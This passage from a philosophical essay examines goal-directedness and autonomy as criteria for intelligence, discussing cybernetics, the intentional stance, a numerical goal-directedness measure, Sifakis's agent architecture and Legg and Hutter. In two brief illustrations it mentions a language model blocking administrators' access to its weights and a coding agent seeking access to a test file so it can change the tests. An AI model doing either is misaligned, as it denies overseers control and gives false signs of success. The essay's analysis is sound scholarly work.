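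In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor emphatically objected to almost everything in their earlier paper, but they accepted some of its implications. Nahas notes that they revised their classification to admit passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle. They also gave the example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if the driver were a mechanism rather than a person.

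The difference doesn't matter to the man on the road, who should get out of the way in either case. The example makes it plausible that one can recognise a purpose without knowing what is inside the car. But it gives no rule that explains why the car has a goal and the stone has none.

In 1959 another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, pointed out that the definition also excludes too much. A cat may wait beside a mouse hole when there is no mouse inside. The cat cannot then be moving towards a correlation with a mouse or be guided by signals from one. Yet it seems to be waiting for a mouse just as much as a cat whose mouse hole is occupied.

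Taylor himself thought that purposive behaviour requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. This explains the case of the empty hole, since the cat may want a mouse and wrongly believe that one is there. But it reintroduces the inner states that Rosenblueth and colleagues had done without, and it implies that thermostats and torpedoes have no goals. An answer with fewer drawbacks is that a goal is a state rather than an object. The cat's goal is then to catch a mouse, and its behaviour can tend to bring that state about even if the cat never succeeds.

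### Persistence and plasticity

What a system's behaviour "tends" to bring about depends partly on what the system would do in other circumstances. Philosophers have usually spelled this out with two conditions, persistence and plasticity. A system shows persistence if it keeps to its goal, or returns to it, when disturbed. It shows plasticity if it can reach the same goal from different starting points or by different routes.

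These conditions exclude the stone, because if it starts two metres to the left, it rolls past the tree without correcting its course. The cat at the empty hole still counts, since it would turn and chase a mouse that came out of another hole.

A marble in a bowl is a harder case because it appears to have both persistence and plasticity. It settles at the bottom from any starting point on the side and rolls back if you push it away. In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel ruled out such cases by also requiring that whatever disturbs the system and whatever corrects the disturbance be able to vary independently. The marble doesn't meet this requirement, because its position on the side determines the force that pulls it back. A heater controlled by a thermostat does, since an electrician could wire the thermostat to respond differently to the same drop in temperature.

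One could also accept that the marble has a goal in a very weak sense and treat persistence and plasticity as matters of degree. The marble copes with one kind of disturbance, but a small dent in the side of the bowl is enough to trap it, because it can't climb out to reach the bottom. James's comparison of a frog with air bubbles rising through water shows what the marble lacks. If somebody puts an upturned jar over them, the bubbles stay under the glass, whereas the frog swims about until it finds that it can get out under the rim, even though it first has to swim down, away from the air. The delivery robot does something similar when it drives away from an address to get round roadworks.

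### The intentional stance

Persistence and plasticity are supposed to be features of the system itself, whereas the American philosopher Daniel Dennett began with how people predict what a system will do. They can use physics, as when they calculate where a stone will land, or rely on a thing's design, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing how it works. They can also assume that the thing has goals and information, and work out what it would sensibly do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. Most people take it towards a chess program, because looking for a good move is much easier than tracing what happens in the circuits.

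The computer scientist Richard Sutton used this idea in a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. Sutton started from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and asked how anyone could tell whether a thermostat was trying to achieve one. He answered that a system seeks a goal if people can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanism. Someone living in the house does best to think of the thermostat as keeping the room at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about how it works.

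On this view, a goal belongs to the relation between a system and an observer, which may seem to let too many things have goals. For example, someone could perfectly predict a lectern's behaviour by saying that it wants to stay exactly where it is. Dennett raised this example himself and replied that attributing a desire to the lectern adds nothing to what we could already predict about it. The same reply rules out goals for the stone on the hill, and probably for the marble.

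A more serious worry is that whether something has a goal seems to depend on what the observer knows. A being that knew the position of every particle in Romeo's body could predict his movements without mentioning Juliet, but it would be strange to conclude that Romeo had no goal. Dennett thought such a being would miss a real pattern. Romeo might climb the wall or bribe a servant to open the gate, and a list of particle movements doesn't show that both are ways of reaching Juliet. So although observers choose whether to look for such a pattern, they don't decide whether there is one to find.

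Sutton's rule surprisingly implies that the oracle has a goal, because the best way to predict what it will say about kidney disease is to suppose that it aims at the truth and find out what is true. Persistence and plasticity give a less clear result. The oracle reaches the same answer however the question is phrased, which is a kind of plasticity, but it does not try to finish if somebody interrupts it. People who present the oracle as a case of intelligence without goals therefore need to say which account of goals they are using.

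### Measuring goal-directedness

In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a numerical measure based on the idea that goals help us predict behaviour, which they called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they define a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it is pursuing that goal. The measure is how much better than chance these predictions are. Researchers want such a measure partly to detect goals that nobody intended an AI system to have.

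Imagine a mouse at a fork in a maze, with food down one branch and nothing down the other. Over many trials it takes the food branch 80% of the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find out what chance predicts. With two branches, chance gives each a probability of 0.5.
2. Find the version of the goal hypothesis that fits best. The hypothesis can't be that the mouse always goes for the food, because a single slip would refute it. Instead one considers mice that prefer food with every possible strength but are otherwise as random as they can be, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. The mouse that fits best takes the food branch with probability 0.8.
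3. Compare the two predictions, using natural logarithms. When the mouse goes to the food, the hypothesis gave that choice 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times the probability that chance did, and ln 1.6 is about 0.47. When it takes the empty branch, the ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and ln 0.4 is about −0.92.

The score is the average of these two values, weighted by how often each choice occurs:

0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × (−0.92) ≈ 0.19

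The score is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always takes the food branch scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and one that picks at random scores zero. The score is not proportional to the success rate, since a mouse that improves from 80% to 100% more than triples its score.

A marble would also score 0.69 if the maze tilted towards the food. To distinguish the marble from a mouse that follows the food, an experimenter can put the food in the left branch on half the trials and in the right branch on the other half. The marble still rolls the same way every time, so it meets the food on only half the trials and its score falls to zero, while the mouse still scores 0.69. This test uses James's method of changing the conditions and adds a numerical score.

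The scores are harder to compare across settings. With four branches, a mouse that always finds the food scores ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, though it may be no keener on food than before. Scores also add up over a series of choices, so a long maze allows a higher total than a short one. A robot in a town may face thousands of choices in an afternoon, so it could score higher than the mouse without being more strongly directed to its goal.

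### Whether the measure can be objective

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one example, a maze contains no cheese, so no route is better than any other, and a mouse searching hard for cheese scores the same as one wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so the result depends on how the researcher chooses to describe the mouse's options.

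The maze without cheese raises the same problem as Scheffler's empty mouse hole, and a similar answer is available. A score describes behaviour in one setting, so a researcher who wants to know about the mouse should try it in several, including some with cheese. The paper describes such problems as easy to fix and mentions a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which first estimates what an agent can do and then compares its behaviour with what an agent of that ability would do if it were fully committed to the goal. A mouse that missed the cheese because of a poor sense of smell would then not be marked down for lacking interest in it.

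The paper has a better argument about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may be trying to win, or to win by a wide margin. Researchers who look inside a system for its goals have the same difficulty. The paper discusses a classifier that Xu and Rivera trained to recognise goal-directedness from the internal states of AI models. Such a classifier still has to distinguish a system pursuing one goal from a system pursuing a slightly more specific one.

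Experiments can settle many of these questions, for example by feeding the mouse beforehand or swapping the cheese for a different kind. No series of experiments will rule out every alternative, but this is true of scientific hypotheses in general. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measurements, yet people generally still regard the boiling point of water as an objective fact. The practical problem is that two descriptions of a goal can fit every test so far and still lead to different predictions about the next situation. This matters a great deal in the paper's other example, a language model that blocks administrators' access to its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because its developers would want to know what else it might try to prevent.

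The paper's remaining argument concerns systems that respond to each other. If two mice in the maze are competing for the same cheese and one sees the other walk away from it, the first has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The rival may be trying to work out the same thing about the first mouse. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions and soon become impractical. But a question can have an objective answer that is too hard to compute. For example, either White can force a win from the opening position in chess or it can't, although nobody has worked out which.

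The paper is right that researchers choose which goal to test for and which options to include, but two researchers who make the same choices and use the same data will get the same score. Similarly, a passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and both are objective. The choice of goal is easy for the delivery robot because the company has already assigned one.

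### Why pursuing a goal is not enough

A thermostat that never makes a mistake scores 0.69 nats for its choice between on and off, the same as a mouse that always finds the food. A high score is therefore not enough to make a system intelligent, because the thermostat would then be as intelligent as the mouse.

The thermostat can warm a room only by switching on the heater. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat as the room gets colder, much as the filings keep pressing against the card. A person in the room would try something else, such as putting on a coat, lighting a fire or calling someone to repair the heater.

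The digger wasp is a more interesting case because its behaviour looks clever at first. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, leaves it there while she goes in to inspect, and then comes out and pulls it inside. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was inspecting her burrow. She came out, found the cricket, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre repeated this about forty times, and she never took the cricket straight in.

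The wasp was pursuing a goal by any of the accounts above. She persisted, found the cricket wherever Fabre put it, and behaved as anyone would predict who assumed she was trying to get it into the burrow. But she responded to the fortieth move exactly as she had to the first. Writers on the mind have often used her as their standard example of mindless behaviour. But in another colony of the same species, Fabre found wasps that gave up the extra inspections after two or three moves and dragged the cricket straight in. Most people would call those wasps more intelligent, though they had the same goal.

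The obvious additions are the other three features on Coelho Mollo's list: flexibility, learning, and generality (or range). The thermostat and the wasp that kept inspecting lack flexibility. The wasps that stopped inspecting had a little flexibility and learning.

The headless frog shows why range matters. It is flexible about which foot it uses to wipe off acid, but a spinal cord can do little more than that, and few people would call the frog intelligent for it. A system with several goals also has to choose which to pursue. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that feedback explains how a system keeps to a target once the target is active, but not which of several possible targets should become active. The paper imagines a personal assistant that receives an urgent warning from its user's work, family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for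 hours. The assistant could handle each of these competently and still do badly by taking them in the wrong order.

Some of the three additions are better supported than others. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. He could keep track of a problem while working on it, so he could still adjust as he went along. Lasting learning may therefore be typical of intelligent systems but not essential, whereas it is hard to think of an intelligent system with no flexibility at all.

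Flexibility is hard to describe without mentioning a goal. A wasp that did something different after every failure, such as digging a second burrow or flying in circles, would be changing her behaviour without being any more intelligent. The change made by the wasps that skipped the inspection was sensible because it got the cricket into the burrow. This is a problem for a critic who may suspect that intelligence consists entirely of flexibility, learning and range, and that goals only give it something to do, even though the oracle has plenty of range and may learn.

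## Autonomy

An engineer who calls a drone autonomous may mean only that nobody is steering it. A philosopher may use the same word for a person who lives by principles she chose herself. The claim that intelligence is goal-driven autonomous behaviour therefore depends on what its defenders mean by "autonomous". The word has at least four common uses:

1. Working without intervention, so that nobody steers the system while it acts.
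2. Choosing subgoals, which are intermediate steps towards a goal that somebody else may have set.
3. Setting final goals, which are goals that a system doesn't pursue merely as a means to something else.
4. Maintaining oneself, as organisms do when they feed and heal.

### Working without intervention

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) tried to distinguish autonomous agents from ordinary computer programs. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time. The system must also pursue its own agenda, and its actions must affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect the data it reads next, and because it stops after each run until somebody starts it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one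 that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify.

Franklin and Graesser accept that the thermostat also qualifies as an agent. They wanted to define the broadest class of agents, so that others could add requirements for particular purposes. The oracle is more like the payroll program, even if its answers influence the next question.

Other researchers measure autonomy by how little a system depends on anyone else. *Autonomy*, by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, describes Barber and Martin's proposal to measure it by who makes the decisions. An agent that decides everything alone has complete autonomy, one that shares its decisions has less autonomy the more partners it has, and one that only carries out commands has none. Such a measure helps designers adjust how much they leave to a system, much as an employer gives a new employee more freedom once she has shown she can do the job. Knowing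 when to make the adjustment is harder, and if designers leave that to the system, it has to judge when it needs help.

An agent can depend on others and still be autonomous. A driver who stops to ask for directions needs help, but she still decides where to go.

### Choosing subgoals

Few people would use a driverless taxi if they had to specify every turn and every use of the brakes. Chai and Railton use this example in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) to explain why people want AI systems that can act. The passenger names a destination, and the car works out how to get there, including in emergencies that leave no time to consult anyone. Yamada calls this weak autonomy in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025), meaning that a system uses its own judgement to choose the means to goals set from outside.

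Plans often fail, so a system also needs a way to change its subgoals when something unexpected happens. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, proposed a scheme for this and built an agent called ARTUE that follows it. An operator gives the agent its first goal. A planning program then produces a list of actions, together with a description of what the world should look like after each one. While it carries out the plan, the agent repeats a cycle of four steps, which a cargo ship on its way to port can illustrate:

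1. Detect a discrepancy. The agent expected calm weather, but it observes signs of a storm.
2. Explain the discrepancy. It supposes that a storm is approaching the ship.
3. Formulate a goal. The new goal is to get the ship to shelter.
4. Manage the goals. The agent compares the new goal with those it already has, puts shelter first, and returns to the delivery when the storm has passed.

The researchers tested ARTUE in a US Navy training simulation. They found that it performed well and that each component contributed.

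It is less clear how much ARTUE decides for itself. According to *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011), experts wrote the rules that tell ARTUE which goal suits which situation, and it can't respond properly to situations the rules don't cover. Powell and colleagues built a version that learns what to do by asking an expert. An automatic stand-in answered its questions to save a real expert's time. The new agent needed 5 training trials in one scenario and 15 in another to reach 90% of ARTUE's performance with hand-written rules. When the stand-in never criticised the agent's choices, an early mistake could permanently ruin its performance.

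Taking shelter is a subgoal, because a ship has to stay afloat to deliver its cargo. But the agents also learned to rescue other ships in distress, which doesn't help deliver the cargo. Rescue is therefore a separate final goal, which the agents got from the experts. So an agent of this kind can switch between final goals without setting any of them itself.

According to *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), if designers could write down the right goal for every situation an agent might meet, the agent would have nothing to reason about and would only have to retrieve the answer. Block's look-up machine holds conversations in the same way, by retrieving stored replies.

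### Setting final goals

In *Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) divide things into objects, agents and autonomous agents. An agent is an object with goals, and an autonomous agent is an agent that also has motivations. In later work with Munroe, they use greed to distinguish motivations from goals. Greed may lead somebody to form the goal of robbing a bank, but it isn't itself a goal because it doesn't specify a state to bring about.

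"Agent" has a very broad meaning in this account. When a diner cuts a steak, the knife counts as an agent because it serves a goal it got from her. She, in turn, might be eating the steak because a doctor told her to eat more protein. If everything got its goals from something else, the chain would never end. It ends with autonomous agents, which generate goals from their motivations.

In the simplest version of this theory, each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or variable, and the agent acts on the strongest one. Suppose the delivery robot has a fixed motivation of 0.6 to deliver parcels. Its "hunger" is 0.2 after a full charge and rises by 0.1 an hour. The robot delivers parcels for the first four hours. After that, its hunger is stronger, so it forms the goal of reaching a charger. By this definition the robot is autonomous, even though an engineer chose every number.

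Yamada's strong autonomy is more demanding because it requires the ability to set and revise one's own goals and values. The robot would have it only if it could change how much delivering parcels matters to it. Aha gives the example of Finn, a soldier in the film *The Force Awakens* who sees something horrific and joins the side he has been fighting. Finn stops wanting what his commanders want, rather than just finding a better way to carry out their orders.

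Even people have strong autonomy only to a degree. Many of us have changed careers or political parties, but nobody chose to dislike pain, and few could stop disliking it by thinking it over.

### Maintaining oneself

Some philosophers and biologists think autonomy begins with being alive. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for agency. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity, be an active source of what it does, and regulate its behaviour by its own norms.

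A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It makes the membrane that separates it from the water, and it powers its own swimming. Swimming towards sugar is also right by a standard that nobody else set, because without food the bacterium would eventually fall apart.

A robot that drives to its charger is doing something similar, but it didn't make its own wheels and can't replace them. If its battery runs out, somebody can recharge it later, whereas a mouse that stops maintaining itself dies.

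### Sifakis's architecture

Sifakis designed an architecture, or general plan, for an agent that both pursues its mission and looks after itself. He presents it as a theoretical model that others can build in different ways. Its central component is a knowledge base, which serves as the agent's long-term memory. The knowledge base contains the agent's mission, its abilities, the physical limits and social rules that constrain it, and its current picture of the world and of itself. It also contains the agent's operating conditions, which are internal states the agent needs to carry out its mission, such as a charged battery or working brakes. Three modules use this information and keep it up to date.

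The perception module turns images, sounds and other raw data into a description of the world. It uses the knowledge base to select what is relevant and to check that the result makes sense. If a car's cameras seem to show a pedestrian where one couldn't be, the module can discard the data or raise a warning.

The reactive module responds to changes in that description. It first works out how a change, such as a traffic light ahead turning red, affects the agent's goals. It then builds a tree of possible futures, in which the agent's actions alternate with events it can't control, such as the movements of other cars. From this tree, it looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the current goals, given what the agent can do, what the rules permit, and which outcomes the agent prefers. The module carries out only the first action before it observes its surroundings again, because other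 drivers may not do what it predicted.

These trees grow quickly. If the agent has four possible actions at each step and its surroundings can respond to each in five ways, every step multiplies the number of possible futures by 20, so looking five steps ahead produces 3.2 million. Sifakis considers this kind of prediction and planning the main weakness of current AI agents.

The proactive module monitors the agent itself. When an operating condition fails, the module produces a set of goals, any of which might restore the condition. Sifakis calls this set a meta-goal. For instance, if a car's charge falls below 15%, the set might include driving to station A, driving to station B, and returning to base. The module rejects any goal that is impossible or against the rules and chooses the best of the rest. It passes that goal to the reactive module, which plans for it as for any other transient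 goal.

Some operating conditions are unrelated to hardware. A car with a map several years old can still drive, but it should detect that it is navigating badly and get a newer map. Sifakis also counts being trusted by others as an operating condition, using the example of a delivery robot in a factory.

The robot can work only if others accept it as reliable. One day its sensors develop a fault and it leaves several packages in the wrong places. The warehouse system, the robots that receive the packages and the human supervisors may all stop trusting it. The proactive module detects that the condition has failed and considers three goals:

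- ask for a diagnostic check of the sensors
- offer to make some test deliveries
- ask people to verify its future deliveries

The robot compares these options by the time and energy they would take and by how urgent its waiting deliveries are. If nothing is urgent, a diagnostic check is probably best, since it could find the fault. If a production line is waiting for a part, human verification would let the robot keep working, though it would take some of the supervisors' time. Test deliveries would be a bad choice while the sensors are still faulty, because the robot would probably fail them and lose even more trust. To choose well, the robot therefore has to understand why the others stopped trusting it, as well as notice that they did.

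### Whether the robot's goals are its own

Engineers decided that the robot should keep the trust of others, so one might doubt that regaining it is really the robot's own goal. According to Sifakis, designers can store the set of possible goals in advance or write rules that generate it, or the system can learn it. A robot with a stored set only chooses from it, while a robot that has learnt what restores trust contributes more of the solution. None of these methods lets the robot question the operating condition that it should keep others' trust.

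Sifakis treats operating conditions as prerequisites for pursuing goals, not as goals themselves. On that view, regaining trust is a subgoal, because the robot needs trust to deliver packages. But the proactive module monitors its conditions continuously, and a badly designed robot might keep doing so after its mission had ended. Suppose the factory closes its delivery service and the robot keeps asking supervisors to verify deliveries it will never make. Trust would then function as a final goal, because the robot would be pursuing it for no further purpose. It would still be an assigned goal, because the engineers put it there.

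The phrase "its own goal" can refer either to where a goal came from or to what the goal does now. Franklin and Graesser say that an agent pursues its own agenda whether evolution or a designer gave it that agenda. This use of the phrase seems reasonable. Nobody chooses to get hungry, but it would be strange to say that a hungry person looking for food is pursuing somebody else's goal.

### Whether only organisms are fully autonomous

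Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, think this approach overstates how autonomous machines are. They call a system "agential" if it is fully autonomous, meaning that it produces and maintains itself. They argue that probably only organisms do this at present. They call current AI agents "agentic" because they seem autonomous but usually need people to supply much of what they do. Simple tools, which don't seem autonomous, are "non-agentic". Gardner and Baulin also suspect that intelligence may not require agents.

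They argue that broad definitions of agency include far too much. Thermostats are agents under Franklin and Graesser's definition, and soap bubbles might be agents under some others. They also argue that talk of an AI system's "beliefs" or "plans" adds nothing precise to a mathematical description of what it computes. Finally, they cite critics who say that systems built on language models have no goals independent of their prompts.

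The argument about mathematical description does not establish its conclusion. A complete physical description can miss a real pattern in what a system does, as Dennett's reply about Romeo suggests.

The argument about prompts is partly right, because a system that gets all its final goals from prompts doesn't set its own. But where a goal came from doesn't determine how the system pursues it. Suppose one doctor studied medicine because her parents insisted, and another chose it freely. Twenty years later, both may work equally hard to diagnose a patient and be equally quick to change a treatment that isn't working. To know how either pursues her patients' health, we have to look at what she does now. Similarly, a system can overcome obstacles and choose between means in pursuit of a goal that a user typed five minutes ago.

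Gardner and Baulin's best argument concerns how organisms work now, not how they began. A bacterium that never finds food dies, so finding food matters to the bacterium itself, whereas nothing bad happens to a thermostat that lets the room get cold. This difference is real and may be important for deciding whether a machine can have interests, but it is much less clear that it matters for intelligence. A bacterium maintains itself very well but has almost no ability to reason. A patient in intensive care may need a ventilator, a dialysis machine and a feeding tube. Her cells still repair themselves, but doctors do much of the work of keeping her alive, and she may be as intelligent as she was before.

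### Four cases

The table applies the four uses of "autonomous" to a thermostat, a driverless car, a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) and a person following orders.

| | Works without intervention | Chooses subgoals | Sets final goals | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No |
| Driverless car | Yes, on roads it can handle | Yes | No | A little |
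| Coding agent | Yes, once a user starts it | Yes | Not normally | Hardly at all |
| Person following orders | Depends on supervision | As far as the orders allow | Yes | Yes |

The car can notice a low battery and drive to a charger, but it relies on mechanics for nearly everything else. A coding agent relies on people even more, since a company supplies its computer and electricity. But the agent makes many choices of its own. If a user asks it to find out why a website is slow and then leaves, it may measure how long each page takes to load, search the slowest page for the cause, try a fix, and measure again.

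The person is the most complicated case. A soldier whose sergeant dictates every movement doesn't work without intervention or choose many subgoals, so by those standards he may be less autonomous than the car. But unlike the car, he can refuse an order, as Finn did. Luck and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent may choose to submit to someone else's authority when that serves its interests, as most of us do when we take a doctor's advice. They contrast this with an imaginary man whose colleague makes him unconscious and uses him as a hat stand. The man serves the colleague's goal of keeping hats off the floor without ever having adopted it.

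A person may have a kind of autonomy without using it. A mathematician who spends the day copying numbers into a form, exactly as instructed, is still intelligent, although nobody could tell that from the form. Any behavioural test of autonomy or intelligence therefore has to give the system choices to make.

### How far current AI agents go

AI agents have advanced furthest in working without intervention and choosing subgoals. Chai and Railton say that AI systems already drive vehicles, make financial trades and regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes. But Sifakis says that current agents provide unreliable services, mostly in digital settings, such as booking a restaurant table. His example understates what agents that write software can do, but his concern about reliability is serious.

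Sifakis gives the example of systems that translate ordinary questions into database queries, which he says are generally right less than 90% of the time. If a job needs ten such queries and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Long jobs would then be nearly impossible without human help. For safety-critical work, he wants no more than about one failure per hundred million hours, which he considers beyond any current AI component.

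The calculation assumes that the agent never notices its mistakes, but a coding agent can often run its program to see whether it works. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten errors, its chance of success at each step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing ten steps rises to about 90%. Working for a long time without intervention therefore depends heavily on noticing discrepancies and responding to them, as the goal-driven autonomy cycle requires. This is harder in traffic, where a car can't undo a manoeuvre that caused a crash.

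Current agents have much less autonomy over their final goals. Chai and Railton say that people still specify most of these goals, leaving agents free to form subgoals and carry out plans. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, shows how independent a system can be within that limit. Its developers found that it played better when they removed human guidance, and it made entirely new moves. But it could not give up the goal of winning or choose to stop playing.

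An agent may also take up an end that nobody assigned without making it a final goal. For example, a coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests might try to get access to the test file so that it can change the tests. Nobody asked for that access, but the agent wants it only as a means to the assigned goal. One way to check whether such an end has become a final goal is to cancel the original task. If the agent kept trying to get into the file when it no longer had any tests to pass, that would be much better evidence that it had a goal of its own.

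AI agents do little to maintain themselves. Sifakis says that most agent architectures only react to external events and lack anything like his proactive module. Even an agent with such a module would mostly manage its own resources, which is far less than building and repairing its own body.

### Which kind of autonomy the claim needs

Defining autonomy as working without intervention is too lenient, because even a thermostat does that. Requiring a system to set its own final goals would be too strict, since nobody thinks people who solve the tasks in an intelligence test are less intelligent because a psychologist set them. Requiring self-maintenance would also be too strict, because it would count against a patient in intensive care, whose need for support has nothing to do with how well she thinks.

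The claim therefore needs systems that choose their own subgoals. This is close to James's idea of reaching a fixed end by varied means, but autonomy requires more than flexibility, because somebody else may be supplying the flexibility. A delivery robot might find its way around roadworks, wait for children to cross and always reach the right address because a driver in an office is steering it by remote control. Anyone watching would see flexible, goal-driven behaviour, but the intelligence would belong to the driver. To credit the robot with intelligence, we have to know that it chose the route itself. Working without intervention therefore matters as evidence of who is making the choices.

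The robot can also share credit with its engineers. If they stored a list of detours in its memory, the robot deserves less credit for choosing one than if it had worked out the detour from a map, even though nobody intervened on either trip.

Requiring a system to choose its own subgoals doesn't clearly exclude the oracle, however. To answer a hard question about kidney disease, the oracle may divide it into smaller questions, decide which to answer first, and try another approach when one fails. It would then be choosing subgoals without help, although they would all concern what to work out rather than what to do in the world. A defender who wants to exclude the oracle must explain why that difference matters to intelligence.

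## The case for the model

Some reasons to adopt the goal-driven model don't depend on any test or on what one decides about the oracle. The model explains why abilities such as memory and reasoning belong together, and it applies to creatures that can't talk. It also fits an account of why brains evolved, and it lets researchers score intelligence numerically.

### What perception, memory and reasoning are for

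Psychologists often define intelligence by listing abilities. A statement by 52 experts, which Legg and Hutter quote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The list doesn't show what these abilities have in common or how to decide whether to add another.

Legg and Hutter's explanation is that all these abilities help to achieve goals. The delivery robot has to see the roadworks, remember which streets it has already tried, work out a detour, and learn that the main square closes on market days. If it lost any one of these abilities, it would fail in some towns where it used to succeed. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, so a machine could be intelligent through abilities that people lack. After comparing ten definitions by psychologists,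 they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

This argument unifies too much. The robot's wheels also help it to deliver parcels, and a squirrel's lungs help it to find nuts, but nobody counts wheels or lungs as part of intelligence. John McCarthy's definition avoids this problem by counting only the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, but the distinction between computation and other kinds of work doesn't depend on goals. A critic can add that memory and reasoning also help the oracle to give true answers, so the abilities might be united by some kind of success, not necessarily success in action.

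### Creatures that can't talk

An experimenter can't tell a rat what to do, but she can reward it with food when it does what she wants. If the rat learns its way through a maze and finds another route when she blocks the first, she has evidence of intelligence that no typed conversation could provide.

The same approach works with babies. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held his hand in front of a matchbox that his son Laurent wanted. At about seven months, Laurent began to hit the hand as if to move it out of the way. He was doing what the delivery robot does at a roadblock, so the same description applies to the rat, the baby and the robot.

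However, this range depends on choosing suitable goals. Legg and Hutter point out that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses, so a test designed around human eyesight could underrate them. An animal may also do badly because it never worked out what earned the reward. They add that if success meant having as many offspring as possible, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

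Babies also seem to know things before they act on them. In the 1980s, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues found that babies of around five months looked longer at a screen that appeared to swing through the space where a box was hidden than at one that stopped when it reached the box. Baillargeon concluded that the babies expected the box to still be there, although babies don't usually search for hidden objects until several months later. Other psychologists dispute her interpretation. If she is right, experimenters who watched only what babies reach for would miss some of what babies understand. A defender can reply that looking is also behaviour, but it isn't obvious what goal the longer look serves.

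### What brains evolved to do

Randall Beer, an American cognitive scientist, argued in *Intelligence as Adaptive Behavior* (1990) that nervous systems evolved to control behaviour. He also argued that researchers should start with how simple animals cope with their surroundings instead of with language and logic. He simulated an insect, based partly on the cockroach, whose artificial nerve cells let it walk, follow the edges of obstacles and find food.

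In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a similar conclusion from the history of life. Single-celled organisms appeared more than three billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, whereas people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. Brooks inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and react to the world, because evolution spent so much longer on the earlier abilities. He built robots that wandered round a laboratory without bumping into things, even though they had no central map of it. As Richens, Abel and colleagues recount in *General agents contain world models* (2025), Brooks thought the world is its own best model.

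But something can evolve for one purpose and later serve another. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any bird flew, but that doesn't make flying a kind of insulation. Brains may likewise have evolved to control movement and later become useful for proving theorems.

The argument from evolution also causes trouble for machines. Developers first train a language model to predict text, keeping the changes to its internal numbers that improve its predictions. If the process that shaped a system determines what its intelligence is, then a language model's intelligence would largely be prediction, which a defender of the goal-driven model presumably doesn't want to say. Evolution therefore gives us good reason to study animal intelligence through behaviour, but not to define all intelligence that way.

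### Turning success into a number

People agree more easily about whether a parcel arrived than about whether somebody reasoned well. Scientists who want to measure intelligence therefore find success an attractive criterion, and several well-known definitions of intelligence depend on it.

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wanted machines to achieve what they called "general intelligent action". They meant that a system could, in any real situation and within limits of speed and complexity, behave in a way that suited its ends and adapted to its surroundings. They theorised that manipulating symbols provides the means for such action, so their theory had to explain action. McCarthy later made the definition less dependent on human beings, and he thought that people, many animals and some machines had different kinds and degrees of intelligence.

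Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built their widely used textbook around the rational agent. As Molina explains it, such an agent uses whatever information and resources it has to make decisions that aim at the greatest success. Aiming at success is different from succeeding, as one of Legg and Hutter's examples shows. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks a player, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by saying yes, and the man keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time. But the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but through luck rather than intelligence.

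Success is also hard to compare across tasks. Molina gives the example of a self-driving car, whose success might depend on journey time, safety, comfort, fuel and tolls. None of these can be compared directly with winning at chess. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for all tasks and agents.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

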